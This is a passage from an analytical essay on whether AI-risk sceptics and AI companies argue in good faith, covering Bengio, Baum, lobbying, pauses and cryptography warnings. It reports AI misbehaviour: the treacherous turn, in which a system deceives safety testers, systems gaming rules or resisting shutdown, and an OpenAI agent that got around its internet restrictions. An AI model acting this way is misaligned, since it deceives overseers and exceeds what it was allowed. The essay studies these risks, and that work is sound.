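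The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, faced the same argument years earlier from Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who had mocked the fear of superintelligence in a popular talk. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) sorts his objections into eleven "inside-view" ones, about whether the reasoning works, and eleven "outside-view" ones, about how the idea and its believers look to a stranger. MIRI grants that appearances are useful up to a point, but claims that they are pretty good in this case. It supports this with an outside-view argument of its own, a list of well-known researchers who share the concern, including Russell and Hinton.

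Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe made the complaint more directly in 2016, in a reply to Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni had surveyed AI researchers and reported that most thought superintelligence was at least 25 years away. His article also quoted someone comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Etzioni later apologised for including the quote. Russell and Dafoe replied that a survey about dates did not address Bostrom's argument, which was about what would happen whenever superintelligence arrived.

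Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, published the most thorough set of replies in July 2024. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he responds to thirteen reasons for not worrying. He argues that the danger depends on what a system can do and what goals it has, not on whether it is conscious or only predicts the next word. He also argues that AI could be dangerous before it matches every human ability. If a system matched the best human AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once to work on the remaining gaps.

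Bengio also responds to the idea that companies will simply build well-behaved AI. Suppose a company gives a system a goal and some written safety rules. If the system can easily reach the goal within the rules, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will probably find a reading of the rules that follows their wording but ignores their purpose. Pinker's objection to the paperclip story doesn't answer this, because the system isn't misunderstanding anyone. But Bengio does assume that the system puts its goal ahead of its owner's intentions.

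Bengio also answers people who have asked him to stop talking about extinction because it distracts from present harms. He says nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet to avoid hurting the campaign against child labour. He would understand the request if it came with a strong argument that catastrophe is impossible, but in his experience it doesn't. He thinks people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms both want public oversight, and that their quarrel mostly helps the AI companies.

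He discusses motives himself, saying that many arguments for speeding up AI come from very rich people and corporate lobbies with money at stake. But he also answers those arguments, and this first complaint is only about people who don't.

### Doubt as a product

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, worried in 2018 about a more organised kind of dismissal. His paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims, such as avoiding regulation or protecting research funds. The same statement can be both.

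His model was the tobacco industry, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe it in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The cigarette companies only had to raise doubt about the dangers of smoking, not prove it safe, because legislators are reluctant to act while scientists seem to be arguing. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. Oreskes and Conway found some of the same scientists raising similar doubts about acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Several were Cold War physicists who seem to have been defending free markets out of conviction, so politicised doubt need not be motivated by money.

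Baum found only hints of this in AI. Nobody was running advertisements against the fear of superintelligence, and of 45 projects to build general AI that he had surveyed, only two dismissed the risks. But he saw three groups with something to protect:

- AI researchers who remembered how funding collapsed after earlier bouts of hype
- public intellectuals with a story to tell about progress
- companies that might face regulation

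He put Pinker in the second group, though he admitted that he knew of no documentation of Pinker's motives. He also expected politicised doubt to work better for AI than it had for cigarettes, partly because the leading experts on AI are the people building it, whereas the agronomists who grew tobacco were not the main authorities on cancer.

One problem with the comparison is that the cigarette companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a statement that theirs could cause extinction. Baum anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that AI companies might voice concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, or might praise the safety of their own designs and cast doubt on their rivals'. Cigarette makers did something similar in the 1950s. When the news about cancer frightened their customers, they advertised filters, and one brand's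 filters contained asbestos.

The comparison with the tobacco industry better fits the parts of the AI industry that play down the danger. The Innovation Council, whose website described concerns about AI safety as hoaxes, behaved more like tobacco companies than Anthropic does, though nobody has shown that the people behind the website knew this claim was false.

A bigger difference is the state of the evidence. When the cigarette companies began their campaign in 1953, hospital records already linked smoking to lung cancer. In a 1950 study by the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, 2 of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other illnesses. Nobody can compile such figures for superintelligence. A person who says that the risk of extinction is highly uncertain is describing the evidence correctly, even if an AI company pays them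 to say it. The cigarette companies' conduct was so bad because they reassured the public about a danger their own scientists had confirmed. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an executive who expects a catastrophe and tells the press that everything is fine. Coxon accuses executives of a mild version of that, saying they tone down their fears in public.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, reverses Baum's suspicion and argues that talk of superintelligence serves a political purpose, as American, British and European policymakers devote their energy to hypothetical future systems. Both suspicions could be correct, since some people in a rich industry may gain from alarm and others from calm.

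Baum's second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), is about remedies. His main example of a false claim comes from Pinker, who wrote that year that the concept of artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many subjects) was "barely coherent" and that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build it. Baum's list of 45 such projects included DeepMind, OpenAI and one at Harvard, where Pinker teaches. Pinker was wrong that nobody was trying, and the mistake mattered because readers might conclude that there was nothing to discuss.

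But Baum also counts as misinformation any claim that later turns out to be false, even if experts still disagree about it now. By that standard, one side of every open dispute is already spreading misinformation, and it might be the side that warns of the risk. This makes one of his remedies risky. He suggests damaging the reputations of people who spread false claims, with messages such as "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". He cites an experiment in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler wrote to a random group of American state legislators, warning them that a fact-checker could hurt their reputations. Those legislators made fewer false statements afterwards. The method suits claims that a fact-checker can check, such as whether anyone is building general AI. Using it on somebody's p(doom) would only punish an unpopular opinion.

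### Starting before there is proof

The third complaint applies even if every sceptic is honest and polite. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines that astronomers discover a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years. Nobody would suggest waiting until the forty-ninth year to start work on deflecting it. When to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long the solution will take.

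Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His point was that companies are spending heavily to build the AI that people worry about, so planning for its dangers is part of the project.

Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody can make a similar calculation for superintelligence. Russell answers this objection with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and had thought of the nuclear chain reaction by the next day. The story is a good reason not to rely on experts who call something impossible, but it doesn't show that experts are usually too cautious. Scientists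 who promised fusion power within a few decades have been making the opposite mistake since the 1950s. Bengio cites ChatGPT, saying that before its release most AI researchers, himself included, thought such abilities were decades away. He concludes that nobody can honestly rule out a short timetable, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up.

The tobacco case shows how slow the law can be. The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999, won in 2006 and defended the ruling on appeal until 2009, more than half a century after the deception began.

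Treaties are harder still. Bengio mentions the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy. He thinks an AI treaty would need a shared interest, which avoiding extinction should provide, and some way for countries to check on each other. Checking is difficult because AI is mostly software, which is easy to hide. He describes the idea of building the most advanced chips so that they run only code approved by a mutually chosen authority. Very few companies can make such chips, so governments might be able to enforce this. But somebody would have to design the chips, manufacture them and replace the existing ones. That would take time, so governments that want this option need to start before the risk is proven.

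Rules that come too early may fit the wrong technology. Amodei argued similarly that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to be worth studying. Bengio proposes laws that state principles and let a regulator fill in the details as the technology changes, as American aviation law does. Such laws would help keep the rules suited to the technology. The argument from lead times strongly supports preparing, for instance by training inspectors and designing ways to verify a treaty. It gives weaker support for slowing AI down now, because that also depends on what would be lost by the delay.

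### Who has to prove what

Sceptics reply that they don't owe anyone a disproof. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the end of humanity within a decade is about as extraordinary as claims get. In 2023 Pinker complained that people who warn about AI build a long chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the passage and largely agrees with it. (Pinker also makes a dig at the other groups these people belong to, which adds nothing to the argument.)

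Bengio puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. Because the stakes are so high and the basic case for danger is plausible, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

Pinker and Bengio assign the burden of proof for different claims. Pinker means the forecast that AI will destroy us, and people who make a forecast should be able to support it. Bengio mainly means the claim that building a superintelligence is safe. Many countries already put that kind of burden on drug companies, which must show that a new drug is acceptably safe before they can sell it. Governments tightened these rules after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects around 1960.

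Still, a builder should have to disprove a danger only if it is plausible enough. A baker, for example, doesn't need to show that a new loaf won't end the world. Bengio thinks the danger from AI is far above that threshold, and cites the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. He concedes that such polls alone are not enough to decide policy.

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, in 2008, some members of the public feared that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. The physicists thought this was absurd, but they investigated it and published their reasons for rejecting it. The most convincing was that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Sceptics about AI risk can't give a similar reply, because no superintelligence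 has ever existed.

### Forecasts that nobody can refute

Sceptics also complain that some predictions of doom can't be proved wrong, because bad behaviour shows that AI is dangerous and good behaviour may mean it is hiding something. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a system passes its safety tests by deceiving the testers and shows its real aims only when it is too strong to stop. In a 2015 paper that Baum cites, the philosopher John Danaher compared people who argue this way to theologians who say that God may have reasons for suffering that we can't understand. In both cases, ordinary observations stop counting as evidence.

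The complaint is correct about the extreme version of the argument, in which a hostile system would pass every test. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new system is secretly hostile. In the extreme version, a pass should leave your estimate at 20%. But if a hostile system would fail 30% of tests, one pass lowers your estimate to about 15%, and ten passes lower it to under 1%, as long as each test is an independent chance to expose the system. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects such failures, because a system would be bad at lying before it became good at it. Baum calls the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel unresolved, and notes that different systems might behave differently.

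Another difficulty is that probabilities such as Hubinger's are almost impossible to refute by waiting. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, another says zero, and you think each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives until then, the chance that the first person was right falls only from 50% to 47%. The sceptic's zero is also almost impossible to refute this way, because only extinction would refute it and nobody would be left to observe that.

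Other warnings are easier to check, because they concern steps that would have to come before a catastrophe.

| Warning | What would count against it | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human level, most likely in 2027 ("AI 2027") | No such system appears, though a short delay would mean little | From the end of 2027 |
| A swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet (Amodei) | Outside evaluators find that the best models fall far short on simulated networks | By September 2027 |
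| Systems with very different goals tend to resist being switched off (Bostrom) | Capable agents accept shutdown even when it ruins their task and they think nobody is watching | Now |

Sceptics have also made testable predictions. Alexander recalls a dispute from 2022, when Marcus pointed out that language models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, Pinker doubted it, and GPT-4 got the sum right. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander won these exchanges, but they were only about whether AI would become more capable, which is the first of the four steps in the warning.

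### Scepticism and refusal to engage

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined Alexander's proposal to debate him and called live debates a spectator sport, according to IT之家. Alexander's reply somewhat supports that description. He joked that he had proposed a debate only because California bans duels, and admitted that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on stage.

Baum gives similar advice to the other side. He repeats a warning to climate scientists not to debate professional deniers, who tend to have worse arguments but perform better, especially on television. He also warns journalists that presenting "both sides" can make a settled question look open. A sceptic who believes the extinction story is baseless could use the same reasoning to refuse an invitation to debate.

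The linguist Emily Bender thinks coverage of the September warnings created undeserved authority. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and gives an example from the BBC's *Newsnight*, where Hinton said that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." A well-prepared sceptic in the studio would have helped, which is a reason for sceptics to take part.

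Pinker turned down one format, but he has engaged with critics in others. He debated AI in writing with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, and argued about it by email with the writer Richard Hanania. Hanania says in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that the exchange helped shape his thinking.

Steven Pinker's critics mostly accuse him of answering the wrong argument. A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* was sad that he had spent years on the subject without showing that he knew about instrumental convergence. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, accused him of attacking "a small village of straw men" in *Enlightenment Now*, according to *Critique of Existential Threats Chapter in Enlightenment Now*. These criticisms are serious, but anyone can check them against what Pinker wrote, and he can correct himself,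 as he did when he conceded he had underestimated language models.

Refusing to engage is different because it leaves nothing to check. Marcus says which part of the story he doubts and what kind of explanation he would need to hear, while Trump does neither in his posts about a hoax. People who warn about AI can be just as evasive, for example when they answer every practical obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it.

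How much harm dismissing the risk does probably depends on who dismisses it. Baum thinks the most important audience for false claims about superintelligence is developers, followed by the institutions that fund and regulate them, and then the general public. A developer that wrongly believes a dangerous system would always show warning signs early may release one that has only learned to pass the tests.

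## Whether the companies' conduct fits their warnings

Suppose you think a danger has a 5% chance of being real, an insider warns you about it, and 90% of insiders would give that warning if the danger were real. If only 10% would give it when there was no danger, the warning should raise your estimate to about 32%. (In a thousand such cases, insiders would give 45 warnings about the 50 real dangers and 95 about the 950 imaginary ones, so 45 of the 140 warnings would be true.) If 60% would warn falsely, perhaps because alarm helps them sell shares, your estimate should rise only to about 7%. If 90% would, it should stay at 5%, because the warning would be equally likely whether or not the danger was real.

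A motive can therefore make testimony worthless, but it doesn't show that the danger is absent. Worthless testimony leaves your estimate of the risk where it was before the insider spoke, and a 5% risk of extinction is large. Someone who learns that Amodei has shares to sell may reasonably stop relying on his word, but they then need to look at other evidence.

A false warning can be an honest mistake or a lie. If Newport is right that some AI leaders got their apocalyptic tone from a subculture, they might sincerely warn of danger 60% of the time when there is none. The companies' writing, lobbying, sacrifices and sales are mostly evidence about whether they are lying. This evidence helps show whether a sincere warning is mistaken only where outsiders have been able to test a product that a company called dangerous.

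### Private emails from OpenAI's founders

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But private emails are better evidence of what people believe, because people write blog posts for an audience. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of abandoning its charitable mission, has made many of the founders' emails public. OpenAI published some of them in March 2024 to defend itself, and Musk's lawyers filed more that November.

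In May 2015 Altman told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would make safety "a first-class requirement".

In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk about an essay in which Scott Alexander questioned whether AI research should be open. Sutskever worried that if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. In September 2017 he and Greg Brockman objected to a company structure that would have given Musk control. They feared an "AGI dictatorship", meaning rule by whoever controlled the first artificial general intelligence.

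None of these people was writing for customers. OpenAI was a charity with no product, and its founders sounded at least as worried in private as in public, so it is very unlikely that they invented the fear to sell ChatGPT. Something similar is true of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In a 2011 interview, when his company was a small start-up, he called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

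The emails also show other motives. Sutskever told Musk that sharing research was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, so OpenAI's public commitment to openness was partly a way to attract staff. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computers and were discussing a profit-making company. In his diary, also released in the lawsuit, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. In the letter about dictatorship, he and Sutskever asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him. The emails from 2015 are therefore clearer evidence than those from 2017.

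They also show that from the beginning the founders used the danger as a reason to build AI. Altman argued to Musk that somebody would build it anyway, so it had better be them. Coxon heard nearly the same argument at Anthropic eleven years later. The argument is convenient for an ambitious person, but Altman was making it before he had investors to impress, so he probably believed it.

### What the companies asked legislators for

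The advertising theory predicts that companies will resist rules that slow their sales, and the theory about protective rules predicts that they will ask for rules their competitors can't afford to follow. OpenAI's record fits the first prediction much better.

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. The following month Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had been lobbying to soften the European Union's AI Act. In a 2022 document that *Time* obtained through freedom-of-information requests, the company told European officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, the most ambitious American AI safety bill of that year, and argued that the federal government should make such rules. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate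 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, although the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023 would have involved roughly that kind of approval.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that a company trying to lock out its competitors would have welcomed. Its behaviour looks more like that of an ordinary company that wants a reputation for responsibility and as few binding rules as possible. This is poor evidence that the company either fears AI or is seeking regulatory capture.

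Anthropic's record is more consistent with its warnings. It first asked for SB 1047 to be weakened, objecting that the state could punish a company before any harm had happened. After the bill's author made changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder successor, and opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years.

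| Measure | Whom it singles out | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, who have extra safety duties | Signed the voluntary code that goes with it | Lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as high-risk, and later signed the code |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed it |
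| SB 53 (law since 2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept compliance with European or federal rules instead |

These thresholds matter more to the capture theory than the companies' statements do. Yandle's signs of a self-serving rule include stricter limits for newcomers and exemptions for whatever already exists. The three laws do roughly the opposite by putting the heaviest duties on the largest developers and leaving most start-ups alone. SB 1047 also let small firms adapt a large model without becoming responsible for it if they spent less than $10 million doing so.

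But a threshold doesn't completely remove the advantage of size. Suppose again that a rule costs $20 million a year. With a threshold like SB 53's, a small start-up would pay nothing, but a challenger that had just passed $500 million in revenue would pay 4% of it, forty times the share a company with $20 billion would pay. So the laws protect small firms well but could still slow down the medium-sized ones most likely to threaten OpenAI or Anthropic.

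A legal threshold based only on the number of computing operations will also start to apply to much smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. SB 53 uses a revenue test to keep its heaviest duties from reaching those smaller companies.

SB 813, another Californian bill from 2025, proposed state-approved private bodies that would certify AI developers. Its original version would have given certified companies a defence in injury lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. A company that mainly wanted legal protection would like SB 813 and have little use for AB 1405, so support for SB 813 would be much weaker evidence of fear than support for SB 53.

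Amodei's latest proposals give up that protection. On 30 November he published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with five rules for Congress to adopt. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists them:

- Companies assess the risks of training and using a model internally as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out compulsory tests.
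- Evaluators get access like that of employees.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones.
- The authorities can block the training or use of a model whose abilities have outrun its safeguards.

Companies that obeyed all five could still be sued for damages, and states could pass stricter laws. Baker had suspected that outside evaluators would help limit the companies' liability, but this plan would leave that liability in place.

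David Sacks still called the plan regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, according to an Axios column reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), and he said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a reasonable objection to compulsory tests if Congress sets the threshold too low, but a bad one to the waiting period, because a firm that adapts a small model to handle hospital bills isn't using it to build the next frontier model. The column also mentions the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason to regulate small models, which makes Sacks's worry about their developers more realistic.

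The self-interested part of Amodei's essay is probably its argument about China. He wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and take stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. He says this would preserve America's lead and so give its companies time to be careful. These restrictions would also hamper some of Anthropic's most serious competitors.

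None of this has become federal law. The agreement that six technology executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary, and it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Anthropic finances candidates who want stricter rules, which is at least consistent with its lobbying, while Brockman has helped to finance the other side.

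### Pauses and broken promises

Delaying a product costs a company something immediately, while asking for a law that may never pass costs it little. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and in September it paused more of its work after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Later that month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

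The delay is decent evidence that OpenAI takes the danger from its agents seriously. It isn't much evidence that the company fears extinction, because any sensible company would hesitate to sell an agent that might break into its customers' networks.

Anthropic's delay is more informative, because it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment. InfoCom reports that he denied any security incident had caused the delay, and that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few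 months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by waiting six weeks while its rivals carried on.

The timing also counts slightly against the idea that the alarm was meant to sell shares, because the essay came after Anthropic's stock-market debut, when the company already had its new shareholders' money. But Amodei and his colleagues presumably still own a lot of shares and want the price to stay high. The shares rose by more than 10% on the day he announced the delay. They were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise doesn't prove investors liked the news, but the delay evidently didn't frighten them much.

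Outsiders also can't be sure which delays were voluntary. In early December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The government may therefore have forced some delays that look like corporate restraint, but VandeHei doesn't name the models.

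On the other side, Anthropic has withdrawn a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outran its safety measures. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

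Kaplan's argument may well be right, but competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the promise. The pledge was easy to keep while no model came close to triggering it, and Anthropic gave it up as the models became dangerous enough for it to matter. In his November essay, Amodei argued for legislation on the grounds that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Anthropic's own reversal is one of the better examples in support of that argument.

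OpenAI has done much the same. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. He then moved to Anthropic.

Anthropic also plans to try a pause of 14 days between finishing a frontier model and using it for research on later ones, while Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Some difference is understandable, because a company that waits alone falls behind. But the planned pause is what Anthropic thinks it can manage, and it is much shorter than Amodei thinks safety requires.

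A company that thinks its models could be catastrophic ought to guard them extremely well, because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, can run the model without its safeguards. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December that assessors had rated both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level security scale from RAND. A company at level three can fend off ordinary hackers but not the spies of a capable state, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic answered that defending against states needed more investment and the government's help. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities.

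All of this shows that the companies will not give up their position in the race for the sake of safety, at least not for long. It is less useful for deciding whether they are lying, because an executive who made up the danger would keep racing, and so would one who believed in it and thought the next company in line was more reckless. Marks described his colleagues at Anthropic as holding roughly those beliefs.

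The companies' conduct shows how reliable their promises are. A voluntary pledge to stop is weakest when stopping would matter, because that is when the pressure to catch up is greatest. This is true even if everyone who signed the pledge meant it.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given topic. The company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Sceptics have mentioned the episode ever since.

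OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then there was little point in keeping it secret, because two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built their own copy in August with about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 was not dangerous by any ordinary standard, and OpenAI's caution looks excessive in hindsight.

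Some evidence supports the suspicion that the GPT-2 announcement was advertising. OpenAI set up its profit-making arm a month later, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in July. But OpenAI gave GPT-2 away instead of selling it. It also described the partial release as an experiment, and nobody there claimed that GPT-2 could cause extinction. The company warned tentatively about spam and propaganda, and the press made the danger sound much worse.

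Claude Mythos Preview was a more serious case. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release this model to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to a group of large technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws first. A sceptic could call this excellent marketing, since Anthropic got headlines about a fearsome product and the attention of some of the world's richest customers.

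The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview that month. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. The institute cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

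Anthropic had said that the model was unusually capable at hacking, and an institute with nothing to sell agreed. The claim therefore held up much better under outside testing than the fears about GPT-2 did, though it may still have been good for Anthropic's business.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

When your browser connects to a bank, it usually relies on a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two numbers from 3,233 takes longer. With numbers hundreds of digits long, it takes so long that nobody can do it. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on this problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography on a different one. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so the US government has been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard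 even for such a machine. In June it gave its agencies until 2035 to finish the change, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. Unreleased Claude models had found a way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems. Anthropic said straight away that this had no practical consequences, because the method beats existing ones only on keys far larger than anyone uses. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi reports that a group of more than 20 outside cryptographers agreed that the attack "falls far short of compromising" the current standards. The group also found good news in the papers, including results that strengthened the case for a related family of codes.

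Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. It said that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It told the operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

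The same day, the NSA issued a second statement with the White House's cyber office and the agency that protects American computer networks. The three said that, in their current assessment, recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) adds that they cited American models' success with previously unsolved mathematical problems as a cause for concern.

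The two statements can both be true, although they sound contradictory. Spies already collect encrypted messages they can't read, hoping to read them later. If a message has to stay secret for fifteen years and someone finds a way to break its encryption five years from now, the sender already has a problem, even though nobody's bank account is in danger today. Upgrading the network next year won't protect a copy that someone has already stolen.

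That night eight large technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the government's advice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet-security company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable. The next day, Google and the browser maker Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. Cloudflare sells protection against hackers and so has a reason to sound worried, but the move means extra work for Google and Mozilla.

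On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Patching software won't remove these flaws, because they lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that the new standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

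VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the government about AI codebreaking since the summer. They had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If he is right, Anthropic knew it was making startling progress and kept quiet about it until after its share sale, which ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) dates to 19 November. A company that used danger as advertising would have had a strong reason to publicise the discovery that month. The government had a say in what the companies disclosed and when, so they may not have been free to publicise their progress, but it had that say only because they had told it about their work.

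Rumours that AI had broken the internet's codes spread for days before anyone published anything. When Anthropic's papers turned out to be harmless in practice, the mathematician Elliot Glazer accused everyone who had kept them secret of causing "unnecessary panic". His complaint was only about the papers, and he made it before the NSA warned about the other discovery.

Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which codes are affected, how much easier the new methods make them to break, or how much computing an attack would take. Outside cryptographers therefore can't check the new methods line by line, as they could the lattice papers. Filippo Valsorda, a developer who works on cryptography, said that the NSA's statement was "not business as usual", while Joseph Hall of the company Quantum Secure Encryption stressed that the government wasn't saying anything had been broken.

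Outsiders do have the word of the NSA, which is extremely good at codes and doesn't sell AI. The agency already wanted everyone to change to the new standards, so it may have welcomed a reason to hurry them. But it works for a president who calls the fear of AI a hoax, and it had no obvious reason to flatter two AI companies. Its involvement makes a false warning less likely than if the companies had spoken alone, and confirms that unreleased models are finding serious weaknesses. It has no bearing on whether an AI would turn on anyone, since the models were looking for weaknesses because researchers had set out to test them.

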